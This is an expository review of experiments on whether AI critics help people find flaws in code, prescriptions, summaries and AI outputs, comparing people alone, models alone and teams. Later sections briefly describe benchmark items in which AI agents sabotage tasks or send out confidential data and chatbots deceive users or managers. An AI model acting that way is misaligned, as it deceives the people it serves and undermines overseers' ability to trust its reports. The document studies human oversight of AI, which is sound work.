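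The code experiment is the closest to the original, because the developers received a list of criticisms and could keep, edit or delete each one. The researchers had planted 48 flaws, from duplicated code to logic errors, in 12 programs. They compared 24 reviews written from scratch with 24 that started from GPT-4's review.

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for those who started from scratch. That is 53% more, close to OpenAI's headline figure, yet they found no more of the planted flaws. Counting only reported issues would have shown a large gain and hidden this result. Two outside developers graded the issues from 1 to 3 for severity, and gave the planted flaws an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional suggestions an average of 1.6, though the two graders agreed only moderately well.

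GPT-4's reviews covered an average of 42% of the planted flaws, and the developers added little to them. In one program, GPT-4 missed a serious bug that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. Developers who had its review tended to concentrate on the lines it mentioned. Together, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working without a review. As in the summary experiment, the reviews appear to have replaced some of people's own searching, but here they helped developers find about as many flaws as they led them to miss.

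The experiment was small, and Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that it may have lacked the power to detect an effect. They estimate that GPT-4's review had almost exactly zero effect on the odds of finding a flaw, with a 95% interval that runs from halving the odds to doubling them. A developer who finds 50% of flaws alone could therefore find anywhere from 33% to 66% with help, so a moderate gain remains possible. A gain in the odds as large as the one on misleading summaries would have taken the developer to about 69%, just outside that range. The real interval is probably wider, because their statistical model did not account for the same person making several judgements.

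The pharmacists' results look more like the original's. They reviewed 40 cases containing 91 prescribing errors, with help on some cases and without it on others. An error counted as found only if the pharmacist also recommended a suitable correction. With help, the share of errors they found rose by 15 percentage points, a relative gain of about a third, and the share of reported problems that were real rose from 52% to 57%. If these rates applied to all 91 errors, help would have added about 14 correct findings and three false alarms.

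With six pharmacists, however, this could easily be luck. Ong and colleagues compared pharmacists alone, pharmacists with help and the model alone, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy (*p* = 0.38). If all three were equally accurate, differences at least this large would appear in more than a third of such experiments. Help seemed to make the pharmacists worse at spotting one common type of problem, unsuitable doses, where their success rate fell from 52% to 43%. The researchers suggest that the model lacked up-to-date dosing guidelines and that its mistakes misled the pharmacists.

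In the students' experiment, Broccia and colleagues gave them two lists of about 40 requirements each, for the video games Arkanoid and Snake, and asked them to mark problems such as vague pronouns and contradictory numbers. Each student checked one list with ChatGPT and the other without it, a week apart. This help was less structured because the students had to decide what to ask and when, so a poor result could come from poor questions as well as poor answers.

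Students scored about 8% lower at spotting problems when they used ChatGPT, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The intervals for the two conditions overlap, so the evidence of harm is weak, but there is no sign of a gain. The researchers also report that students who started with ChatGPT improved less between sessions. Those students all did the second list without ChatGPT, so the effect of the order is hard to separate from the effect of the help.

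Some evidence from outside OpenAI supports the direction of the 2022 result, but no independent group has shown a statistically clear gain of that size. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason, but it may be the quality of the critic. GPT-4 covered fewer of the planted flaws than developers typically found alone (42% compared with 50%), whereas Claude found slightly more prescribing errors than the pharmacists did (51% compared with 46%). People may need a critic at least as good as they are before its list makes up for the searching they no longer do.

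### Better critics, but few tests with people

All these experiments used models now well behind the best ones. In 2022, OpenAI's model wrote substantially less helpful critiques than people did. Recent models often find more flaws than people do, at least on some kinds of text. In *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI systems that review research papers, one system found 64% of a pooled set of critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviews.

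Similar results come from hospitals, where doctors made the errors in their ordinary work. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 300 flawed reports to three radiologists and to the model Qwen3. The model identified 96% of the errors, and the radiologists identified between 45% and 67%. The gap in noticing errors may be smaller, because an answer counted only if it also put the error in the right one of five categories.

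*Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller difference. The model DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of the errors in the comparison, junior radiologists 80% and senior radiologists 78%. Even this small lead may be overstated, because the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to look for candidate errors when preparing the answer key. People without medical training found only 38%, so they had the most to gain from a good critic.

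Neither hospital study measured that gain, because neither had a condition in which people worked with the model's findings. Wang and colleagues did have the radiologists rate the model's explanations, which averaged 4.57 out of 5. But a reviewer can rate an explanation highly and still fail to act on it, or act on one that is wrong.

Tufano and colleagues come closest to testing people with a near-perfect critic. In another 24 reviews, they gave developers a list of every planted flaw, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as AI-generated. The developers kept almost everything on the list, so they usually reported all the planted flaws. They took 57 minutes on average, compared with 42 for developers working from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. Every item on the list was correct, so the experiment could not test whether developers would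 reject a false one.

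## Compare the team with the person alone and the model alone

AI help can make people more accurate and still leave them less accurate than the AI system alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time when they could see an AI system's prediction, while the system alone was right 73% of the time.

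Cabrera and colleagues used the same design for classifying pictures of birds, again with a system that was right 73% of the time. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system. Only the bird result shows complementarity, because the team (a person with a model's help) did better than either the person or the model alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues call this "synergy", and they use "augmentation" for the weaker result in which the team beats the person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) adds "impairment", where help makes the person worse, and "automation", where the model does best alone. A team whose accuracy is only the average of its members' accuracies cannot achieve complementarity. Complementarity requires that the person and the model make mistakes on different items, and that the person is fairly good at judging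 which of them to believe.

Most experiments don't test the model alone, so we can't use them to distinguish complementarity from augmentation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 451 experiments that compared people with and without help from generative AI, but only 54 of those experiments also tested the AI alone.

### CriticGPT

The code-review study by McAleese and colleagues tested the team, the person alone and the model alone. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique Python code that ChatGPT had written. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful.

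The reviewers were contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, and their median self-reported Python experience was five years. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, and they took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. Assisted reviewers started with a form containing CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to.

Some of the code contained planted bugs, and the rest contained natural ones from ordinary rating work. The planted bugs were more severe on average.

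Contractors then scored critiques they had not written. They worked blind, comparing four critiques of the same code side by side. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique mentioned the known bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it included a trivial complaint or an invented bug, and how good it was overall.

People with CriticGPT wrote comprehensive critiques, meaning ones that missed no clear and severe problem, much more often than people alone. They did so about as often as CriticGPT alone. They invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did, but more than people without help. McAleese and colleagues show these rates only as bar charts. They do give figures for how often the scorers preferred one critique to another on the natural bugs:

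| Comparison | Share of comparisons won | 69% interval | 95% interval (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with CriticGPT against person alone | 60.4% | 58.0% to 62.8% | about 56% to 65% |
| CriticGPT alone against person alone | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% | about 58% to 67% |

The published intervals are narrower than usual because they cover 69% rather than 95%. The 95% intervals also exclude 50%, so the scorers preferred both the team's critiques and CriticGPT's own to those of unaided people. The results don't suggest that the scorers preferred the team's critiques to CriticGPT's.

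CriticGPT's lead over people was larger on the planted bugs, where scorers preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. This test resembled its training, most of which had used planted bugs.

The way reviewers used the form helps explain the team's results. They often left CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. They were mostly filtering its list, and filtering can remove invented bugs but can't find real ones that CriticGPT missed.

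A more cautious model might have done this filtering without a person. McAleese and colleagues could test this because their software generated 28 candidate critiques and chose one using a quality score plus a bonus for each passage of code it criticised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also invented more. On natural bugs, changing the bonus did not let the model match the team, whose critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints at a similar level of comprehensiveness.

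This is the study's best evidence of complementarity because it compares the team with a range of versions of the model. But the ratings it uses are not very reliable. Scorers agreed well on whether a critique mentioned the known bug, but much less on whether it was comprehensive or contained invented bugs.

### What the 60% figure measures

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the study, states near the top that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". Further down, it states more exactly that a second contractor preferred the team's critique to an unaided person's more than 60% of the time.

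The team won 60.4% of its comparisons with unaided people, counting a tie as half a win, so the figure would have been 50% if scorers had seen no difference. It does not mean that people found 60% more bugs or that 60% of their verdicts were right. Preference is also a loose guide to accuracy, because a scorer could prefer a critique for its style, even though scorers were told to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise ones. And since CriticGPT alone won 62.8% of its comparisons with unaided people, the team's result can't show that the person contributed anything.

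McAleese and colleagues also tried to measure accuracy directly. They gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Seeing critiques of both solutions did not significantly change their accuracy. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but drew only one critique of each. The critic was also an early version without the search over candidates. The comparison task by Saunders and colleagues showed no clear gain either.

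Another result is weaker evidence that critiques help reviewers than it first appears. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases that person agreed that the problem was serious. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down "flawless" answers that severely only 6% of the time. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. Some of the gap may come from CriticGPT's selection of answers to re-examine, which is useful but does not make the reviewer better at finding errors.

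When OpenAI later described a newer code reviewer, it wrote that CriticGPT had shaped its methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

### Results across many experiments

It takes more than one study to establish how often teams outperform the better of the person and the AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

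They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which puts accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), with a slight correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means that the average person with help would score higher than about 74% of people without it.

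| Experiments | Team against the better of the two | Team against the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| AI better alone | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | +0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
| Person better alone | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) | the same comparison |

On average, help improved people's performance, but the team did worse than the better of the person and the model working alone. The second row is a reason to be cautious about reports of a large gain, because help improves people most when the model is much better than they are, which is also when the team falls furthest short of the model.

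Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the model at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. This would fit both the bird and hotel review results, but they did not test it. Part of the shortfall may also come from the method, because the team is compared with the higher of two noisy scores, which tends to be slightly too high.

The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than their better member (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended, teams did better (+0.19), although the interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero. Judging whether a piece of work is sound or flawed is a decision task, while listing its flaws is closer to a creation task. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, so the meta-analysis provides stronger evidence about verdicts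 than about critiques.

The type of data affected both comparisons. The type of AI and the year of publication affected only the comparison with the better of the person alone and the model alone, and the experimental design affected only the comparison with people alone. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to either comparison.

The +0.64 may be too high, because statistical tests showed signs that researchers publish more readily when help improves on the person alone. The tests showed no such signs for the comparison with the better of the person alone and the model alone. The results also varied enormously, and about 98% of the variation in this second comparison reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. A new experiment could easily show complementarity even though the average is negative.

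Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) that the average is too pessimistic because participants had little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. Participants typically judged about 30 items in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, teams did slightly better than their better member alone (+0.12), whereas teams without feedback did worse (−0.17).

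Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the conditions may differ in other ways. People who check AI output for a living may not get much feedback either, since they don't hear about flaws that no one found, so the more pessimistic figure could be the realistic one for them.

### Do the results apply to newer AI?

The search for the 2024 meta-analysis ended only months after chatbots became popular, and most of the experiments used older systems that predicted a label or a number. The losses may have been disappearing, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken on their own, showed no overall effect in either direction.

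The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis, again found losses. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) but fell short of the better of the person and the model alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company checked another 30 and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. A bigger limitation is that the shortfall was calculated from the 54 experiments that tested the AI alone, which may not be typical. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models are well behind current ones. The direction of the 2024 result seems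 to hold for chatbots too, but its size in any particular review task is unknown.

Unlike the earlier analysis, the update found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this finding is exploratory. In most error-detection experiments, both judge the whole item.

### When people count the same evidence twice

In principle, extra information should never make a decision worse, because an ideal reasoner could ignore it. Amin and colleagues therefore split the effect of AI help into the value of the information the AI adds to the person's knowledge and the loss from combining that information with the person's knowledge badly. AI help makes decisions worse when the loss is larger than the value.

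People can combine their own judgment with an AI's badly by mistaking repeated evidence for independent evidence, which economists call correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies this mistake. It comes from largely the same MIT group that the university publicised in November 2026. In the paper's model, the person and the AI each see some of the available clues. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, and *trust* is the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence.

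An invented example shows why a more accurate model may not help. A reviewer has three clues, A, B and C, about whether some code contains a bug. Each clue is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The reviewer follows the majority and is right 78.4% of the time. An assistant then reports how many of its own clues suggest a bug and how many suggest there is none. The reviewer adds these to the tally without realising that some may be the same clues, and tosses a coin if the total is tied.

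| Clues the assistant has | Assistant alone | Reviewer with assistant | If the reviewer counted each clue once |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and E (both new) | 70.0% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| A, D and E | 78.4% | 80.2% | 83.7% |
| A, B and C | 78.4% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| A only | 70.0% | 74.2% | 78.4% |

Giving clue A to the assistant that has D and E makes it more accurate, but the reviewer now counts A twice and becomes less accurate. The assistant with A, B and C is just as accurate, but it only doubles the reviewer's tally, so the reviewer becomes more confident without being right more often. In WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release about the study, Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers, compares this to an echo chamber.

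Kong and colleagues use clues that vary in strength, so ties don't occur. They write τ_H and τ_A for the total evidence that the person and the AI hold, λ for overlap and β for trust. If the person completely ignores the overlap, the team's accuracy is

Φ( (τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A)) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the strength of the evidence into a probability of being right. The last term under the root is the penalty for double counting. Alone, the person's accuracy is Φ(√(τ_H/2)), and the AI's is Φ(√(τ_A/2)).

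Suppose a person is right 76.0% of the time alone (τ_H = 1), gives the AI's evidence full weight (β = 1) and already has 90% of the AI's clues (λ = 0.9). An AI that is right 59% of the time lowers the person's accuracy to 75.4%, and one that is right 65% of the time lowers it further, to 75.1%. The AI has to be right about 74% of the time before it helps. Above about 77%, the AI alone is more accurate than the team.

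These losses are small. By the same formula, a person who gives the AI no more than full weight loses at most about 1.4 percentage points to double counting, compared with working alone. The invented example exaggerates the effect because its clues are few and equally strong.

In the paper's model, a capable enough assistant makes people more accurate even if they don't realise that it is telling them something they already know, unless its information overlaps completely with theirs. However, the assistant may be more accurate still without them. The press release on WebWire overstates the problem by saying that even the most capable assistant won't make such people more accurate.

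### One dataset, two verdicts

Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, a collection of multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning that people answered with and without AI. They used 2,199 cases in which someone answered alone, saw a chatbot's response and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 61.2% for the first answers to 82.4% for the final ones. With GPT-4o, the team was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, the team scored 79.5% and Llama alone 78.7%, too close to tell which was more accurate.

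Double counting can explain little of this. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out people ignoring the overlap completely. The main problem was that people trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, the AI's help could make people perform worse than they did alone only if the overlap were above roughly 86%.

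The researchers then simulated a better-calibrated person, who chose between the two answers using the participant's stated confidence and the model's record on each question. With GPT-4o, the simulated person chose the model's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real participants, and accuracy rose to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the simulated person was 1.4 points less accurate than the real participants, probably because the participants could read the model's reasoning, which the simulation didn't use.

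Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used the same collection and reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-4o. They measured its accuracy alone at 71% and found that people working with it did better. The two studies seem to disagree mainly because their figures for the model alone differ. Kong and colleagues kept only cases in which the chatbot had recommended a definite answer, which probably excluded many of the questions that were hard for it, and the two studies used different sets of answers. Any claim of complementarity depends on the model-alone score, so that score should come from the same items as the team's score, with the same rules for vague or missing answers.

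The choice of test items can also create an apparent advantage for the team. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed an experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and explanations but could not talk to it. On average, the teams had beaten both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, the advantage remained for the two tasks on judging the sentiment of a text but not for the one on logical reasoning.

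Complementarity is possible. McAleese and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model did better on two sets of questions than either people alone or the model alone.

### When the team only matches the model

Teams often do about as well as the model alone, as they did with CriticGPT's coverage of bugs and with Llama. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, physicians working on five clinical cases averaged 28.97 points alone and 33.62 with AI, while the AI alone averaged 33.80. (The paper calls the physicians' gain a "116.1% quality improvement", but their score with AI was 116% of their score without it, so the gain was 16%.) With only five AI-only results, the study could have missed a real difference of about a point in either direction between the physicians with AI and the AI alone.

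When the team performs the same as the model alone, the most obvious explanation is that the person adds nothing. A reviewer who accepts everything the model reports will match it exactly, and the reviewer's time is wasted. The person may instead be removing some of the model's false alarms but also discarding some real flaws, or spending a lot of time on the filtering.

Overall accuracy can't distinguish a reviewer who approves every flag from one who removes equal numbers of correct and false flags. In the earlier example of 100 outputs, the model flagged 30 flawed outputs and 12 sound ones and was right on 78. A reviewer who approved every flag would also be right on 78. A reviewer who kept the flags on only 26 flawed outputs and 8 sound ones would get the same score, with four fewer false alarms but four more missed flaws.

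CriticGPT's results support the second reading, because the team covered about as many problems as the model and invented fewer. The main drawback was the labour, since an experienced programmer typically needed most of an hour to critique a short piece of code. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know what balance between missed and invented bugs is best for training, because finding out would require a separate training run for each setting.

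It may also make sense to keep a person involved even if the model scores higher. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the person alone as the right baseline where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI does not share human values. The last case matters when the work under review also comes from an AI system. CriticGPT, which checks ChatGPT's work, started from the same partly trained model as ChatGPT, so it may share some of ChatGPT's blind spots.

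Some experiments in 2025 and 2026 avoided the choice by collecting the person's and the model's judgements separately and deciding item by item which to use. That works only if the person is right on enough of the items the model gets wrong, and seeing the model's answer first may make the person right on fewer of them. In the advice experiment that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed, the teams beat both of their members on average, but on every item the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone.

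## Split the results by whether the model was right

People tend to do better when they see a model's correct answer and worse when they see a wrong one. Overall accuracy combines these two effects, so a gain on the many items the model gets right can outweigh a loss on the few it gets wrong, even though a human check matters most on those few. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends reporting people's responses to correct and incorrect AI outputs separately.

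This takes two rates. The *correction rate*, written *q*₀, is the share of items the model gets wrong on which the person is right. Its counterpart, *q*₁, is the share of items the model gets right on which the person is right too. Together they give the person's accuracy:

accuracy = P(model right) × *q*₁ + P(model wrong) × *q*₀.

The correction rate covers all the model's mistakes, including false alarms, so it differs from the flaw-finding rate. A person who passes a sound output that the model flagged has corrected the model without finding a flaw.

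In the invented example of 100 outputs, the model was right on 78, and help raised the person's score from 70 to 72. Those totals are compatible with the following split:

| Outputs | Person alone | Person with help |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (78) | 58 right | 66 right |
| Model wrong (22) | 12 right | 6 right |
| All (100) | 70 right | 72 right |

Here *q*₁ rises from 74% to 85%, while *q*₀ falls from 55% to 27%. The person is right slightly more often but corrects about half as many of the model's mistakes.

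The loss matters most if someone can choose between the person's verdict and the model's. The *oracle ceiling* is the accuracy of an ideal chooser, who picks the right verdict whenever either of them gives it. It equals the model's accuracy plus the share of items on which only the person is right. In the example, the ceiling is 90% (78 + 12) without help and 84% (78 + 6) with it.

### An early fact-checking experiment

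Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found this pattern with ChatGPT in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool fact-checkers. Workers saw the claims either alone or with one of four kinds of help. ChatGPT's explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

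| Help | Accuracy where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. The passages helped whether the model was right or wrong, but where the explanation was wrong, people who saw it did worse than chance. The overall figures don't show this difference, so they make the explanation look like the better choice, especially since people needed only about one minute per claim with it, compared with two and a half with the passages.

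The fall from 49% to 35% is uncertain because, with 16 people in each condition, it is only about 1.7 standard errors. The difference between one explanation and arguments for both sides (35% versus 56%) is clearer, at about 2.5 standard errors.

People who rejected a wrong explanation often did so because it contradicted itself. One claim was about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried. ChatGPT called it false, then gave facts that confirmed it. A reader can spot that contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes, but a newer model may be less likely to make such a mistake.

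### Eight datasets and two forms of help

Shi and colleagues ran a much larger test of the split, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people. For each of the 3,957 items, three people answered alone, three others answered with one form of help, and three more answered with a second form. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

With the first form of help, people saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, each with a short justification. They did not see the model's confidence. With the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit those answers and had to supply the rest. The model then combined everything into a final answer for them to review.

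| | Candidate answers: without → with | Subtasks: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the model was right (*q*₁) | about 76% → 83.5% | about 78% → 89% |
| Right when the model was wrong (*q*₀) | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the items. For the candidate answers, the formula gives

- without help: 0.653 × 76.3% + 0.347 × 36.7% = 62.5%
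- with help: 0.653 × 83.5% + 0.347 × 20.6% = 61.7%.

Overall accuracy hardly changed with help, but people got only about 280 of the roughly 1,370 items Sonnet got wrong right with help, compared with about 500 without it. They made up for most of this loss by getting about 190 more of the items Sonnet got right.

The same behaviour would look like a success with a more accurate model. If the model had been right on 90% of the items and the two rates had stayed the same, its help would have raised overall accuracy by about five points, even though people would still have corrected far fewer of its errors.

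A more accurate model also makes the loss harder to measure. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a fall from 36.7% to 20.6% takes about 120 independent judgements per condition on items the model gets wrong. If the model is wrong on a tenth of items, each condition needs about 1,200 judgements in total.

The loss also appears in individual people's answers, before they are combined by vote. With each dataset weighted equally, the correction rate fell by 12.6 points with candidate answers (95% interval 9.3 to 15.8) and by 10.8 points with subtasks (8.0 to 13.7).

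Voting does affect how much the help appears to improve accuracy, though. On CulturalBench, a set of questions about cultural knowledge, showing people candidate answers raised individual accuracy from 60.2% to 66.9%, but it raised the accuracy of the three-person vote only from 71.0% to 71.6%. Voting cancels out mistakes that people don't share, and people who have seen the same suggestions probably make more of the same mistakes.

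### How the help led people astray

On one item from Liar's Bench, a dataset about deceptive chatbots, people did worse when they saw Sonnet's candidates. A user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend", and it chose one that assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the chatbot said it had no information about that. The answer key labels this deceptive, and all three people working alone agreed. Sonnet's candidates included both verdicts, with a reason for each, and two of the three people who saw them chose "not deceptive".

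This was common on Liar's Bench. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of those who picked a candidate picked the right one. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured, so its justification for the wrong answer was probably more persuasive.

The subtasks could also steer people. For one pair of chatbot replies, Gemini had already answered every question in its breakdown, including which reply was better overall. All three people agreed with its wrong choice, although everyone working alone had chosen correctly. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers rather than contributing their own.

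### Large differences between datasets

The overall figures combine very different results. The table gives human accuracy by dataset on the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing.

| Dataset | Task | Alone | Candidate answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-Aware | When groups should be treated differently | 37.9% | 69.0% | 72.4% |
| SHADE-Arena | Spotting sabotage by AI agents | about 61% | 66.0% | 71.7% |
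| BBEH-Safety | Reasoning puzzles | 39.9% | 41.6% | 48.3% |
| Attune | Choosing the better chatbot reply | 46.1% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
| CulturalBench | Cultural knowledge | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| SafeAgent | Spotting unsafe plans for a household robot | 84.7% | 82.6% | 84.1% |
| Liar's Bench | Spotting deceptive messages | 46.9% | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| FACTS | Factual questions that need a search | 80.4% | 53.3% | 76.7% |

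The candidate answers lowered accuracy by 0.8 points overall, but without FACTS they would have raised it by about one point. Accuracy on the 300 FACTS items fell by 26.3 points. The assistant had no web search, so that fall may reflect poor suggestions more than poor judgement by the people who saw them.

FACTS explains much less of the fall in the correction rate. The Sonnet used as the benchmark could search the web and got only about 56 of the FACTS items wrong, or 4% of all its errors. Even if help had turned all of those from corrections into mistakes, that would account for about four of the 16 points.

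On SafeAgent, assistance changed overall accuracy only slightly, but it made people worse at rejecting unsafe plans. People working alone failed to reject 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 18.8% when they had candidate answers and 15.1% when they had subtasks. They became better at accepting safe plans, which offset most of the loss in overall accuracy.

### What could distort the comparison

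Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. Each form of help also used a different model, so the experiment can't show whether the form or the model caused the differences in results.

The split uses the model's separate benchmark answers, not the advice people saw. Sonnet's candidates could include the right answer on an item it had got wrong in the benchmark, or only wrong answers on an item it had got right. The fall in *q*₀ therefore shows that people's errors overlapped more with the model's, but not how often people followed bad advice.

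Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. In one SHADE-Arena transcript, people with help seemed to have trusted the model's verdict of "suspicious" too readily. The researchers read the transcript and found that the agent had sent out confidential data, as the model had described.

Two problems with the data nearly changed the results. The researchers first included older answers from people working alone, so FACTS had about seven unaided answers per question but only three assisted ones. A vote among seven people is usually more accurate than a vote among three, so assistance looked less helpful than it was. On CulturalBench, their software rejected 25.8% of the unaided answers over formatting, but almost none of the answers given with subtasks. Until the researchers corrected this error, it accounted for most of the subtasks' apparent benefit on that dataset.

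### The oracle ceiling and the failure of routing

On 12.7% of all items, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong. Adding Sonnet's own accuracy of 65.3% gives an oracle ceiling of 78.0%. For Gemini, the ceiling was 76.6%. Help lowered both ceilings, to about 72% for Sonnet and people who saw its candidate answers, and to about 71% for Gemini and people who used its subtasks.

However, the ceiling also counts lucky guesses, so a high one doesn't prove that people know something the model doesn't. If every question had two possible answers, an ideal chooser between Sonnet's answer and a coin toss would score 65.3% + 17.4%, or nearly 83%.

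Patterns in the disagreements are better evidence of human knowledge. In one part of Liar's Bench, an AI trading agent reports to its manager after receiving insider tips. People correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, while the reverse happened on only two. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

To use that knowledge, a system has to choose between the two verdicts for each item, which researchers call *routing*. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing. Even when they picked the rule that did best on each combination's test items, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model. Across the whole test set, the best rule scored 68.0%, against 67.0% for Sonnet alone and a ceiling of 79.1%.

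Most of the rules relied on confidence, which only weakly indicated whether an answer was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For agreement among the three people, the figure was 64%. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer five times out of five, so one rule failed to choose 39 correct human answers. Another rule always chose Gemini and so missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

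Routing also changes the value of help, because a router already has the model's answer. It gains little when people agree with the model more often on questions the model gets right, but it loses the corrections they no longer make when the model is wrong. With the best routing rule, pairing Sonnet with people who had seen its candidate answers scored 67.5%, slightly below the 68.0% with unaided people.

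### Help on the items where the model was unsure

A few months earlier, a partly overlapping team tested a narrower use of help in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). They gave people help only on the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, since a system would be most likely to send those to a person. People saw the model's two most likely answers and an explanation of each.

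| Low-confidence items | Alone | With two answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Model wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |
| All (122) | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |

With help, people did about as well as the model, which was right on 37.7% of these items. Their gain was statistically significant where the model was right (*p* = 0.006) but not where it was wrong (*p* = 0.213). Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. In support, they report that when the model's main answer was wrong, people adopted a suggestion from it 61% of the time, and were then right in only 22% of those cases.

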